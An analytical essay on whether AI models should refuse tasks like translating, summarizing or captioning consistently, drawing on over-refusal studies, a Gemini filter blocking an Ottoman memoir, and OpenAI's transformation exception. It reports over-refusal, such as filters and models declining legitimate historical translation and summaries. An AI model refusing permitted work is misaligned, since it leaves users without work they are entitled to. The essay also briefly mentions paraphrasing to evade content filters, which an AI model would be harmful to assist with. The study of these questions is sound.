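# Should an AI Model That Refuses to Describe Something Also Refuse to Draw, Translate or Summarize It?

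## Refusals, tasks and what counts as the same content

Developers train AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to decline requests for help with violence, fraud or abuse, and often add filters for the same purpose. Whether a model declines depends on both the content of the request and the task. For example, a model may summarize a violent passage and then decline to translate it, even though the user already has the passage and the model has just processed all of it.

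Fu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks*, found that language models would summarize long malicious documents but often refused to translate them. However, when Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, tested nine models on nine everyday tasks with 1,357 harmful texts, translation produced harmful output more often than summarizing did. The two findings may not conflict, because Chu and colleagues counted harmful outputs, and a model can write a harmless summary of a harmful text without refusing anything.

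### What a refusal is

A refusal is a response that declines all or part of a request, whether it comes from the model itself or from a filter around it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sorted 3,200 responses from 16 models into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance. They judged each response by what it delivered, because models sometimes say they are refusing and then do the task anyway, or say they will help and don't. By that standard, a translation that silently drops three sentences is a partial refusal, even if the reader never notices.

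Whether a reply is harmful and whether it is a refusal are separate questions. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill" (stop) a running Python process. The correct answer and the reply "I can't provide instructions for acts of violence" are both harmless, so a classifier that looks only for harm cannot tell them apart. The second reply is an over-refusal, meaning that it declines a request the applicable policy permits.

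That definition depends heavily on what the "applicable policy" is. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, count any refusal to do a benign task as over-refusal, however harmful the text inside it. One of their examples is a request to translate into French a question about making a toxic gas at home. Chu and colleagues instead treat a model that translates harmful material as having failed, citing a professional code of ethics under which translators should turn down material that could harm the public. A model that refuses to translate weapon-making instructions therefore makes an error by Maskey and colleagues' standard but passes by Chu and colleagues'. Better measurement won't settle this, because the disagreement is about what the policy should be.

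### Where a refusal comes from

Some refusals come from the model itself, which has learned in training to decline certain requests and does so in its own reply, usually with a reason. Li and colleagues distinguish reasons of capacity ("I can't open images"), policy ("my guidelines don't allow it") and ethics ("this would hurt someone"). Most of the models they tested relied mainly on ethical reasons.

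Other refusals come from a filter, a separate program that blocks the model's inputs or outputs by category. In *LLMs for Translation*, Tekgürler (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate an 18th-century Ottoman memoir sentence by sentence. After two passes, 174 of the 755 sentences still had no translation. Gemini's filter scored each prompt for hate speech, dangerous content, harassment and sexually explicit content. These content categories don't distinguish making a threat from translating one.

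One blocked sentence mentioned a blacksmith's workshop. The Ottoman word for a workplace means a brothel in modern Turkish, and Tekgürler suspects that this word set off the filter. With the filter off, Gemini translated it correctly as "forge", so the filter, not the model, had been the obstacle. A sexual passage involving a minor stayed untranslated even with the filter off, which Tekgürler attributes to deeper settings that users cannot change.

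Requests for pictures often go through a separate image system with its own rules. In the system described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), a language model compares the request with policy before anything reaches the image generator. A monitoring model then checks the input text and images, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it. The system can therefore block a picture because of how it came out, even when the request was acceptable.

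Each layer adds its own refusals. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports tests of an earlier image generator on conversations that outside testers had written to get around its safeguards. With filters alone, the system avoided over-refusal 94.1% of the time. When OpenAI added the chat model's refusals, that fell to 85.6%, while the share of results without a policy violation rose from 95.5% to 97.1%.

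It is hard to tell from outside which layer produced a refusal. El Touny (2026), in *Silenced by Design*, asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarize two published pieces on the use of AI in the war in Gaza. Copilot declined, citing blocked content, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all produced summaries. El Touny attributes the refusal to a system-level block imposed by the developer, which is plausible, but a trained model could have produced the same words. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complains that an image request returned only a notice that "the safety system" had rejected it, although ChatGPT accepted the same kind of request. When a product summarizes a text but won't illustrate it, the two answers may come from different programs, possibly without anyone having decided that the tasks deserve different treatment.

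### Six tasks

A task is what the user asks the model to do with the content. Source content is text or an image the user supplies for the model to work on. Developers sometimes state this distinction in a model's standing instructions. For example, *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tests a prompt that includes the sentence "Separate the user's task from the content being processed." Most of the mismatches people notice involve six tasks.

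| Task | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Writing anew | A request | A new text |
| Drawing | A request, sometimes with a text to illustrate | A new picture |
| Captioning | A picture | A text about what the picture shows |
| Translating | A text | A version in another language |
| Summarizing | A text | A shorter text |
| Editing | A text or picture, plus the changes wanted | An altered version |

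Translating, summarizing, captioning and editing are transformations, which rework source content. Writing anew starts from a request alone. Drawing can do either, since a user may ask for "a battle" or paste in two pages of a novel and ask for an illustration.

Whether a model refuses can depend on the task as well as the text. Maskey and colleagues paired the same passages with different instructions, including translating, picking out keywords, labelling parts of speech and continuing the passage, and found that a small Llama model's refusals varied with the instruction.

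"Describe" can refer to two of the six tasks. "Describe a stabbing" is a request for new writing, in which the model has to invent the scene, while "Describe this photograph of a stabbing" is a request to caption a scene the user already has. A model that accepts the second request and declines the first has not obviously contradicted itself, though a user who remembers only that it "wouldn't describe a stabbing" may think it has.

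Edits also vary in how much they change. Fixing the commas in a paragraph barely changes its content, but an image edit can keep a person's face and replace everything around it. Neither the photograph nor the instruction alone shows what the result will be, so OpenAI checks input images and prompts together for malicious edits.

### Four examples

Four pieces of content make useful test cases, because the possible harm sits in a different place in each.

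Tekgürler's manuscript is a war memoir by Osman Agha, who spent 11 years as a prisoner of war in Austria. In one sentence, he describes how Austrian officers shot some of their own soldiers, who were robbing and murdering Muslims, but failed to stop the rest. Gemini's filter blocked the sentence as harassment and hate speech, although it rated the severity low in both categories. The violence was real, but it happened long ago and a witness is reporting it.

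A hate leaflet from the 1930s attacks a minority in the language of its day. Its author believed every word and wrote it to persuade. A historian may want an English translation for a seminar, and someone else may want one to hand out.

Suppose a document contains instructions that, whatever their purpose, a competent reader could follow to cause serious harm. The text does not have to be offensive, because the information makes it dangerous.

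The last is a sexual picture of a real adult. The person in the picture has the most at stake, and much depends on whether they agreed to the picture and to what the user now wants to do with it. If the picture contains no words, there is nothing to translate, but a model could caption it, edit it, or draw another one like it.

### Three senses of "same content"

Anyone who claims that a model treated the same content differently has to specify whether the topic, the information or the wording stayed the same.

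Take the dangerous instructions. A newspaper article about the document shares its topic, and a reader could learn from the article that such documents exist without learning how to do anything. A paraphrase that keeps every step shares its information, even if no sentence survives intact. A photocopy shares its wording. (For a picture, the counterpart of wording is the exact image.)

The six tasks keep these things to very different degrees. A grammar fix keeps nearly all the wording. A translation keeps the information and follows the wording closely, though it may share no words with the original. A summary keeps the topic and some of the information, and how much depends on its length and what the user asks it to focus on. A caption puts some of a picture's information into words but doesn't keep the picture itself. Writing something new may keep only the topic. A drawing made from a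 text keeps whatever the text specified, but the model has to decide details the text left out, such as a face or the position of a body.

Chu and colleagues scored harmful outputs from 1 to 5 for groundedness, meaning how well the information in an output matches the text that the user supplied. Translations, polished texts and summaries all averaged above 4.9. In one of the lowest-scoring tasks, the model received a harmful text and an instruction to write posts on the same topic about an invented ethnic group. The resulting harmful posts averaged 3.2. They keep the topic, but much of the rest comes from the model. Groundedness is limited as a way to compare tasks because it measures where an output's information comes from, not how much of the source remains, which is why summaries scored as well as translations.

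Apparent inconsistencies often shrink once it is clear which sense of "same content" is meant. A model that summarizes the 1930s leaflet and declines to write a new one gives different answers on the same topic, but only the summary involves the original leaflet's wording. It is harder to explain in this way why a model would correct the memoir's spelling but decline to translate it, since both tasks keep all of the information.

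### Uniform refusals and coherent refusals

A model's refusals are uniform if it refuses every task on the same content or complies with every one. They are coherent if its answers differ between tasks only where a stated reason supports the difference. If a stated reason calls for different answers and the model gives identical ones, its answers do not follow from that reason.

Suppose a developer says its model refuses hate material to avoid adding new propaganda to the world, but may help people read what already exists. One model refuses to write a new leaflet in the style of the 1930s but translates an old one. Its answers differ by task, but they are coherent because they follow the developer's reason. A second model, with the same stated reason, refuses every task involving the old leaflet. Its answers are uniform but incoherent, because the reason allows translation. A third model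 translates the old leaflet but refuses to summarize it. Its answers are neither uniform nor coherent, because a summary would also help people read existing material.

Coherence in this sense is a modest standard, because the answers only have to fit the developer's reason, which could itself be a bad one. It also can't be applied without a reason, and filters often block content without giving one. Li and colleagues, who classify such blocks separately as technical errors, remark that a block of this kind is about as bare as a refusal can get. The reason then has to come from a written policy. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, includes a transformation exception that bears directly on the leaflet and the memoir. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarizes the rules as allowing a model to transform some restricted content when the user has supplied it.

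## The argument for refusing every task alike

If a model refuses to translate a document, it may seem odd that it will summarize it. Set out in full, the complaint has three premises:

1. What justifies a refusal is the harmful material in the content.
2. Every task on that content puts the harmful material into the output.
3. A model should treat like cases alike.

If all three premises are true, all tasks on the same piece of content are alike in the one respect that matters, and a model that refuses one should refuse them all. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

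### Whether the content alone justifies a refusal

Developers judge at least one kind of material by its content alone. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) bars sexual content involving minors in every circumstance, including when the user supplies the text and only wants it transformed. OpenAI places no other content under a blanket ban. It reorganized the document in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

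For most other content, a refusal is a judgment about an act. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists eight considerations for weighing a possible harm. A model could estimate one or two of them, such as severity, from the content alone. The rest depend on the request and the people involved. They include how likely the harm is, whether the information is freely available, whether the model would cause the harm directly, and whether anyone consented.

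Consent matters most for the sexual picture. Suppose the adult in it agreed to it last year and withdraws that agreement today. The picture is the same, but a model now has a reason to refuse that it lacked yesterday. A defender of uniform refusals could count consent as part of the content, but the right answer would still vary by task, because people consent to particular uses. Someone may be happy for a website to caption the picture but object strongly to an edit that puts them in bed with a stranger.

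It matters who is speaking in the leaflet, because the writer of a new leaflet makes its accusations, while a translator reports accusations somebody else made (philosophers call this the difference between use and mention). The memoir has a violent subject, but it is hard to find anything harmful in it, so a defender of the argument can say the model should perform every task on it. The premise fits the dangerous instructions best, because the information stays dangerous whoever asks for it.

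The defender's best reply is that a model can observe only the text, not effects or intentions, so it should judge the text. This is a fair point about intentions, but the model can also observe the task, which is evidence about who is asking. Anthropic suggests imagining that 1,000 different people sent the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. People who want a one-word sentiment label for a set of weapon instructions are probably sorting documents, since the label is useless to anyone building the weapon, whereas people who want a complete translation are more worrying.

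Work on complicity, meaning a contribution to someone else's wrongdoing, helps to explain why the task matters. In *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of a framework by the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, a helper's blame is:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether the helper acts voluntarily and knows both that they are contributing and that the act is wrong. Badness is how bad the main wrong is. Contribution covers, among other things, how essential the help is and how close it is to the harm. Shared purpose is how much the helper's aims overlap with the wrongdoer's.

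The content of a document mostly bears on badness, while the task changes the contribution. Suppose a would-be poisoner has instructions in a language they can't read. A translator supplies something the plan needs, but someone who labels the document "technical" supplies nothing. If contribution and shared purpose are both zero, so is the blame, however terrible the plan. (A model may not be the kind of thing that can bear blame, but the developers who decide what it will do certainly can.)

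Lawson (2013) argues in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* that people who knowingly participate in a collective harm are blameworthy whether or not their own part made any difference. On this view, someone who sorts leaflets for a hate group can't excuse themselves by saying that sorting is harmless. Similarly, if a user says they are preparing a recruitment drive for the group, a model has good reason to refuse to label, summarize or translate a leaflet. But the user's purpose is what justifies refusing all three tasks, so the model should still label the same leaflet for an archivist.

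### How much of the content reaches the output

Three users might submit the same four pages of dangerous instructions in German, with one asking for a sentiment label, another for a two-sentence summary and the third for a full English translation.

The label "neutral" would fit a harmless manual equally well. A reader learns from the summary what the document is for, but not how to do it. The translation contains every quantity and step, and makes them available to people who couldn't have used the original. OpenAI accordingly treats disallowed content in another language as the same content. So the second premise is false of the label but true of the translation, and it would also be true of a three-page "summary" that kept all the steps.

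In their experiments on over-refusal, Maskey and colleagues made a similar distinction, counting sentiment analysis and translation as benign tasks but not rephrasing. They excluded rephrasing because a rephrased harmful instruction can itself be a harmful instruction, but so can a translated one. Their classification is easier to accept for their toxic-gas prompt, because translating the question into French doesn't teach anyone how to make the gas, though translating an answer might.

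A defender could say that a user might get harmful content by asking a long series of narrow questions and assembling the answers. Anthropic raises this worry about users who split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. It is a good reason for a model to consider the whole conversation, but it doesn't justify refusing to give a sentiment label, because even a thousand of those labels would not contain a recipe.

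A better reply is to limit the premise to tasks that reproduce all of the harmful material. It then follows that a model should usually give the same answer to requests to translate, closely paraphrase or make a clean copy of the same instructions. This conclusion is much narrower than the original, but it is still useful because it rules out refusing one of these tasks and performing another without a further reason.

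The harmful feature that has to carry over into the output differs by example. The leaflet harms people by insulting them and persuading readers. A faithful translation is meant to preserve that force, while a summary such as "the author blames the minority for unemployment and calls for a boycott" reports the claims and loses most of it. An edit of the sexual picture can carry over its harm, but a caption may not, depending on whether words can expose someone as a picture does, which is a question about the medium. A translation of the memoir carries over all of its violence, but that is no reason to refuse if reading about the violence was never harmful.

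### What treating like cases alike requires

The maxim goes back to Aristotle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) explains, it requires equal treatment for people who are equal in some relevant respect, but it has no content until someone specifies which respects are relevant. Aristotle also distinguished numerical equality, which gives everyone the same and is just only when people are equal in the relevant respects, from proportional equality, which gives people what they are due.

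Refusing every task on the same content resembles numerical equality. A proportional policy would withhold more where the output would do more harm. Under that policy, a model given the dangerous instructions would supply the label, summarize them without the steps, and decline to translate them.

Treating tasks differently can mean treating the people who need them differently. If a model corrects the spelling in the German leaflet but won't translate the text, it helps a historian who reads German and fails her student who doesn't. On one reading of Aristotle's principle, a difference in treatment must be justifiable to the people it affects, so the developer owes the student a reason.

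Some philosophers add a presumption of equality, which puts the burden of proof on whoever favors an unequal distribution. The presumption is about goods that a political community distributes, and it has critics even there, so applying it to refusals is only an analogy. It still seems a sensible default. If nobody at the company can explain why the model summarizes a document but won't translate it, the difference is most likely an accident.

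A defender might want more from the maxim than this. In *Should Like Cases Be Decided Alike*, Johnson and Jordan (2025) answer critics who call the maxim vacuous by formalizing it and deriving further principles from it, including Aristotle's proportionality. They find it more demanding than its supporters suggest, and think it decides more cases than we would want.

One could use a demanding version to argue from a chain of similar tasks, but the small differences between them add up. A literal translation of the leaflet is much like a free translation, which is much like a modernized version, which is much like a new leaflet in the same style. If each pair of neighbors must get the same answer, the first and last must too. Yet to write the new leaflet, the model composes the accusations itself and fits them to present-day readers, which a literal translator never does. Any exact cutoff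 between the two tasks will look arbitrary, as a voting age does, but that doesn't make them alike.

### Whether uniform refusals are easier to predict

Even if tasks differ in relevant ways, there might be practical reasons to ignore the differences. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, a paper on legal precedent, points out that a system of precedent also treats unlike acts and decisions as alike, because doing so serves other goals. For AI models, one such goal might be predictability. A historian with a long memoir to translate would like to know before she starts whether the model will stop halfway.

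OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for a clear public framework for model behavior. Anthropic grants that clear rules are more predictable than case-by-case judgment and harder for users to manipulate, but it generally prefers judgment because rules often fail in unforeseen situations. In ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, a columnist doubts that the result is very predictable.

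However, a rule can be predictable without treating every task alike. Users could learn "the model will translate hateful texts you give it but won't write new ones" as easily as "the model won't touch hateful texts."

The uniform rule is also harder to predict than it looks, because users still have to guess which texts the system will count as hateful. In Tekgürler's memoir, Gemini's filter blocked a sentence about a blacksmith's workshop, which few people would have expected. Under uniform refusals, a mistake like that would block every task instead of one.

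Explaining refusals would probably help users more than refusing every task alike. Li and colleagues collected 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72% were identical: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." A user who receives that sentence can't tell whether the problem was the topic, the wording or the task, and learns little about what will happen next time. Newer models more often give a reason.

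One clear advantage of uniformity is that nobody has to decide where one task ends and another begins. "Translate this and make it punchier" is partly translation and partly new writing, and reasonable people could classify it differently. Anthropic thinks firm rules make the most sense when errors are severe enough that predictability becomes critical. That could justify a blunt rule for requests to reproduce weapon instructions, but it would be a poor reason to refuse to correct the spelling in the memoir.

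### When another task gives the same output

If a model won't explain a dangerous process but will produce an equally complete explanation when the request is presented as a different task, the refusal prevents little, because it delays a determined user by only a minute. How well a refusal protects against harm therefore depends on the most permissive task that gives an equivalent result.

I find this the most convincing argument for uniformity, and developers already accept part of it. OpenAI tells its models to treat disguised disallowed content the same as the plain version. Mowshowitz notes that the 2026 Spec also bars models from getting around prohibitions through delegation or indirect action. Both rules apply to the result regardless of how it was produced.

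The argument applies only to tasks that can substitute for each other. It is strong for dangerous instructions, because a reader needs only one usable copy and the wording hardly matters. A translation, a detailed summary and a diagram with every step labeled could all serve that reader, so permitting one undermines a refusal of the others. Permitting a sentiment label doesn't, because the label wouldn't give the reader the instructions. Users also can't use translation to get instructions they have never seen, since they have to supply the text. What a model adds when the user already has the content is a separate question.

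The argument is weak for the memoir. Suppose a model declines to translate the passage about the soldiers and then summarizes it in detail. The summary does get around the refusal, but it puts nobody in more danger, so the model should have translated the passage.

The other two examples lie in between. Translating the old leaflet partly undermines a refusal to write a new one, since somebody could hand out the translation, although propaganda from the 1930s may not persuade many readers now. Refusing to draw a real person naked would achieve little if the same system would edit an ordinary photograph to make them appear naked, but a caption for the sexual picture would not be a substitute for either image.

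The argument also assumes that the only point of refusing is to keep something from the user, but people often refuse because they don't want to take part. Anthropic says that readily giving step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases would be out of character for Claude, even if the user could find them elsewhere. Such a refusal can make sense even when it prevents nothing because the user can get the same output another way.

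### The opposite error: complying with every task

The three premises imply that a model should treat every task alike, but not whether it should refuse them all or do them all. If all tasks involving the leaflet are alike and a model may translate it, the model may also write a new one. Someone who objects to an inconsistent refusal could therefore end up defending a model that refuses nothing.

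There is a serious case for holding users responsible for whatever they do with a model's output, on every task. A word processor handles every document alike, and hardly anyone holds its maker responsible for what people type. OpenAI reasons this way about some requests. It wants its models to refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but to tell a shopkeeper which methods to watch for, even though a thief could use the same list. OpenAI calls this "not ideal" and treats such misuse as the human's wrongdoing rather than the model's.

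Refusals also do harm. Anthropic tells Claude never to regard an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, and considers the risks of overcaution as real as the risks of harm. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* argues that staying silent about an injustice can amount to complicity in it. The paper concerns people who know of a wrong, so it applies only loosely to software. Still, Osman Agha wrote about soldiers he saw murder Muslims, and a developer whose product won't translate his account makes it harder for people to learn of those murders.

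Complying with nearly every task is right for the memoir, but it causes problems in the other examples. A model that complied with everything would write a new leaflet for today's readers. It would fill in a missing step in the dangerous instructions, which no word processor does and which OpenAI prohibits even when it lets models transform what a user supplies. It would also edit the sexual picture however the user liked, although the person in the picture has no say in the conversation.

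Holding the user responsible doesn't clear the helper of responsibility. Anthropic compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a student who then breaks in. The first locksmith is more culpable, but the teacher may still have done wrong. Under Lepora and Goodin's formula, a helper who shares none of the wrongdoer's aims can also be to blame if they knowingly and voluntarily contribute to something bad.

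The benefits also differ between tasks, and a policy of uniform compliance doesn't account for this. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, hold that contributing to a wrong can be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve some greater good, though it remains wrong in itself. A translation of the old leaflet could meet that test, because historians and their students need to know what people read in the 1930s. It is harder to name a good that would outweigh the harm of a newly written leaflet, since it provides no evidence about that period.

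Anthropic's thought experiment with 1,000 users shows how the two errors compare. Suppose 990 of them want a text translated for study and 10 want to misuse it. If the text is the leaflet, refusing everyone deprives 990 people of a translation and only inconveniences the other 10, who could hand out something else. If the text explains how to make a weapon that could kill thousands, one success among the 10 could outweigh everything the other 990 gain. The balance therefore favors translating the leaflet but not the weapon instructions, even though the proportion of misusers is the same.

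When nobody can explain why a system allows one task and blocks another, the developer can therefore remove the difference by refusing both or permitting both. Refusing both is safer for the dangerous instructions, while permitting both is safer for the memoir.

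## When the user already has the content

A user who asks for a translation already has the text, so a model that translates it seems to give away less than a model that writes it for someone who may have nothing to start with. OpenAI (2025) relies on this difference in its Model Spec, which lets models translate some material they may not write.

### A formula for incremental harm

Incremental harm is the harm that a model's output makes possible beyond what was possible without it. A simple way to estimate it is to multiply three numbers:

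incremental harm = chance of misuse × gain × severity

The chance of misuse is the probability that the person asking will try to hurt someone with the output. The gain is how much the output raises that person's chance of succeeding. Severity is how much harm a successful attempt would do.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one request in 1,000 comes from someone who would try to use the dangerous instructions. Having them would raise that person's chance of success from 1% to 11%, a gain of 10 percentage points, and each success would injure 100 people. If a model writes the instructions from scratch, the expected harm is 0.001 × 0.10 × 100 = 0.01 injuries per request, or one for every 100 requests.

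If the user supplies the instructions in German and asks for an English version, the gain depends on whether they could already understand the German. A fluent reader gains nothing, while someone who reads no German and has no other translator gains the full 10 points. If one misuser in ten reads no German, the average gain is 1 point.

| Request | Chance of misuse | Gain | Injuries per success | Expected injuries per request |
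|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the instructions | 0.1% | 10 points | 100 | 0.01 |
| Translate them, if every misuser reads German | 0.1% | 0 points | 100 | 0 |
| Translate them, if no misuser reads German | 0.1% | 10 points | 100 | 0.01 |
| Translate them, if one misuser in ten reads no German | 0.1% | 1 point | 100 | 0.001 |

With the mixed group, translating does a tenth as much harm as writing, which is a good reason to treat the two tasks differently but doesn't show that translating is safe. If a success would injure 10,000 people instead of 100, each translation would cause 0.1 expected injuries, ten times as many as writing the document that would injure 100.

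The chance of misuse may also differ between tasks. Someone who has already found a weapons manual may be more serious than someone who asks a model for one out of curiosity. If one translation request in 100 came from a misuser, translating would do as much expected harm as writing. But people who screen documents for a living also submit such material, which lowers the share of requests that come from misusers.

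The numbers hardly matter for Osman Agha's memoir, because the severity is close to zero and so the product is too. Translating the 1930s leaflet would mostly help someone who wants to hand it out and needs it in a language passers-by can read. A new leaflet about current events would probably help that person more.

The formula fits the sexual picture less well, because a user can hurt the person in it without learning anything. "Gain" then has to mean what the new version lets the user do to that person. A caption for the user's own records may add very little, but an edit that puts the person in bed with a stranger gives the user a new way to humiliate them.

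The formula also leaves out benefits. A developer still has to compare the expected harm with what honest users would lose if the model refused.

### What OpenAI's exception covers

In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells models to accept "limited requests to transform or analyze content" when users supply the content themselves, even when the output would normally break the rules. It lists seven tasks: translating, paraphrasing, summarizing, classifying, encoding, formatting and improving grammar. This quotation and later ones from the Model Spec come from the October 27, 2025 version unless another date is given.

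Models need this exception because OpenAI otherwise treats a translation of disallowed content as disallowed too. The exception covers two of the Spec's categories, restricted content and sensitive content. A model may produce restricted content, such as hazardous information and sensitive personal data, only under the exception. It may produce sensitive content, such as gore and hateful material, either under the exception or in a suitable context, such as a historical one. A historian with the leaflet can therefore appeal to either, but a user with the dangerous instructions can appeal only to the exception.

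The Spec introduces its list of tasks with "includes", so the list may not be complete, but every task on it is performed on text. The list omits captioning a picture, editing one and drawing an illustration. Elsewhere in the Spec, OpenAI defines the content of a message broadly enough to include images and audio, so one could argue that a caption counts as a transformation. That argument is harder to make for a drawing, because the model has to invent whatever the text left out.

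OpenAI also doesn't define "limited". The word could refer to the length of the request, how dangerous the content is, or just the conditions that follow. This matters most for dangerous instructions, because the Spec bans detailed steps for making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons as restricted content, and then allows some transformations of restricted content.

The stronger of two reasons to refuse to translate a weapons manual is one of OpenAI's general commitments, that its models should never facilitate the creation of such weapons. A cautious model might also refuse because the ban and the exception both have the Spec's highest level of authority, and OpenAI tells models to default to inaction when two principles at that level conflict. But an exception is meant to override a rule, so the two hardly conflict.

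### The conditions

The user has to provide the content itself. A model may not use a link, a reference or a title to fetch disallowed material and then transform it. A user who names a banned manual without pasting in any of it hasn't shown that they have the text. The condition is strict when the link leads to a public page that the user could easily open. It makes more sense when the page has disappeared or is behind a paywall, because the model would then be supplying something the user doesn't have.

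The output has to come from what the user supplied. OpenAI forbids models to add new disallowed content, refine dangerous details or "create or infer missing parts". Otherwise a user could write a recipe with blanks, call the task editing, and have the model fill in the important parts.

Models also may not clarify or correct instructions meant for harmful or illicit activities. This is hard to reconcile with permission to translate them and improve their grammar. Suppose a German sentence has two readings, only one of which would work. An ordinary translator picks the reading that makes sense, which corrects the instructions. To follow the rule, a model would have to keep the ambiguity or mark the passage as unclear. Even correcting punctuation can clarify which quantity belongs to which step.

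The exception applies to "information, not actions", and OpenAI says that calling a prohibited action a translation doesn't make it acceptable. For example, a model might translate a fraudulent email into Spanish so that a bank can warn its customers. But an AI agent with access to a mail account could not justify sending that email to 500 people by saying it was converting a draft into messages.

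Wanting the material for research doesn't help. The Spec has no "good cause" exception that would let a model add new disallowed material for a legitimate study, so a historian can ask for a translation of the 1930s leaflet but can't ask for three invented ones to compare it with. (OpenAI has a separate rule on quoting hateful material for education.)

The exception overrides only the policies on restricted and sensitive content, so other policies still apply, including the one against helping with illicit behavior. To illustrate that policy, OpenAI says the model should refuse to calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for a user who wants to know how much explosive to buy, but should do the calculation for a user who mentions no plan to build anything.

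Helping adds almost no harm in either case, because anyone can look up the volume of a sphere. OpenAI would have the model refuse the first user because helping would be "an implicit endorsement" of what they intend to do. The same reason can apply to a transformation. If someone supplies a threatening letter, says they plan to send it to a neighbor and asks for a Polish version, the model should refuse even if the user could write the Polish version without help.

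OpenAI's total ban on sexual content involving minors also covers transformations of material the user supplies. The user already has that material, so incremental harm in the narrow sense can't explain this part of the ban. A better explanation is that the harm to the child doesn't depend on what a reader learns, and that people rarely have an honest reason to want another version. The ban still allows factual, non-graphic discussion, including a person's account of having been abused.

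A user may meet all these conditions and still get a refusal. The conditions apply to the model, and OpenAI reserves the right to add precautions elsewhere in its systems, such as blocking particular requests or monitoring for unusual activity. It also describes the Spec as a target that its models do not yet fully meet.

### Two easy examples

OpenAI gives two examples of requests that a model should accept. In one, the user asks how to say "is weed legal here? where can i get it?" in German. In the other, the user uploads a PDF of an alumni directory and asks for a table with each person's name, class year and phone number.

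We can learn very little from the cannabis example, because a tourist asking about the law gains nothing dangerous from a German translation, and a phrasebook could supply most of the words. A model that refused to translate the question would be reacting to its topic rather than to any danger.

The directory is a better test because it involves other people. OpenAI tells models not to gather the home addresses and private phone numbers of a company's employees, yet it wants them to extract phone numbers from a file the user supplies. This follows from the exception, since the numbers are already in the file. But putting them in a table can make them more useful. An automatic dialer can work through a table of 3,000 numbers overnight, which nobody is likely to do by hand from a PDF. An alumni office organizing a reunion would want the table for the same convenience.

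Neither example involves content that could seriously hurt someone. Mowshowitz criticizes many of the new examples in the October 2026 Spec because their answers are overdetermined, so they don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. The complaint applies to these older examples too. A request to translate half a page of a weapons manual would have shown OpenAI's limits much more clearly.

### How the rule has changed

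OpenAI published the first draft of the Spec on May 8, 2024. Its *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) describes the draft as a guide for the researchers and trainers who shape OpenAI's models. The draft, reproduced as OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec*, contained a much broader exception. It said a model should "never refuse the task of transforming or analyzing content" that the user had supplied, even when the preceding rules on weapons, privacy, copyright and sexual material would otherwise forbid it.

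Read literally, the 2024 wording required a model to translate anything. OpenAI's commentary narrowed this slightly to tasks that use directly supplied content and don't add significant new information. The draft already included both examples but did not explain why it should matter that the user already has the content. It told models to assume that users had the right to provide the content, and relied on monitoring and reports to address misuse.

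OpenAI rewrote the rule in February 2025. It changed "never refuse" to "comply with limited requests" and added the bans on refining dangerous details and filling in missing parts. It also added the statement that the exception covers information rather than actions, and the argument from incremental risk. A later version from before September 2025 has the same wording. The October 2025 version differs only in the rule's authority level, which OpenAI had renamed from "Platform" to "Root" that September.

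The history is harder to follow after that, partly because OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would stop publishing a blog post for every update. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for the August 18, 2026 update list guidance on relationships with teenagers, false premises, and models' capabilities and limits. Neither these notes nor those for the December 2025 update mention the exception, although both refer to smaller edits.

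OpenAI made a larger revision on October 29, 2026, reorganizing the Spec around five values, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is harm minimization, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Mowshowitz found that OpenAI had moved or reworded many passages, so the October 2025 wording may no longer be current.

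### Having a text and being able to use it

OpenAI's argument for the exception is that if a user already has access to some content, "the incremental risk for harm in transforming it is minimal". Set out step by step, it runs:

1. A user who supplies content already has access to it.
2. Someone who has access to content can do little more harm with a transformed version.
3. Many other tools can make the transformation anyway.
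4. Many people have legitimate reasons to want it.
5. So the model should usually comply.

The argument works well for spell-checking. A person who can type out a set of instructions can already read them despite misplaced commas, and any word processor will find the spelling mistakes.

The argument works less well for translation, because "access" can mean two things. A user who has a German document but can't read German has access to the paper or the file, but not to the information in it. The first premise is true when "access" means possession, but the second is plausible only when it means being able to understand the content. In the worked example, the difference between the two meanings amounted to 10 percentage points.

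Transformations can also help people who understand the original perfectly well. Suppose a website blocks the leaflet by looking for certain phrases. Its distributor could ask a model for a paraphrase that keeps the message and changes the phrases. They would learn nothing from it, but they could now post the leaflet. Encoding a text could serve the same purpose. (Some summaries also make material easier to use, even though they contain less of it.)

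One could repair the rule by asking whether the user can already *use* the content. A model will often have some evidence of this. Someone who writes fluent German and asks for tidier paragraphs can evidently read the document, while someone who pastes in a page and asks "what does this say?" probably can't. But refusing to translate for everyone who can't read the original would defeat the purpose of translation. The historian's student needs the leaflet in English because she reads no German.

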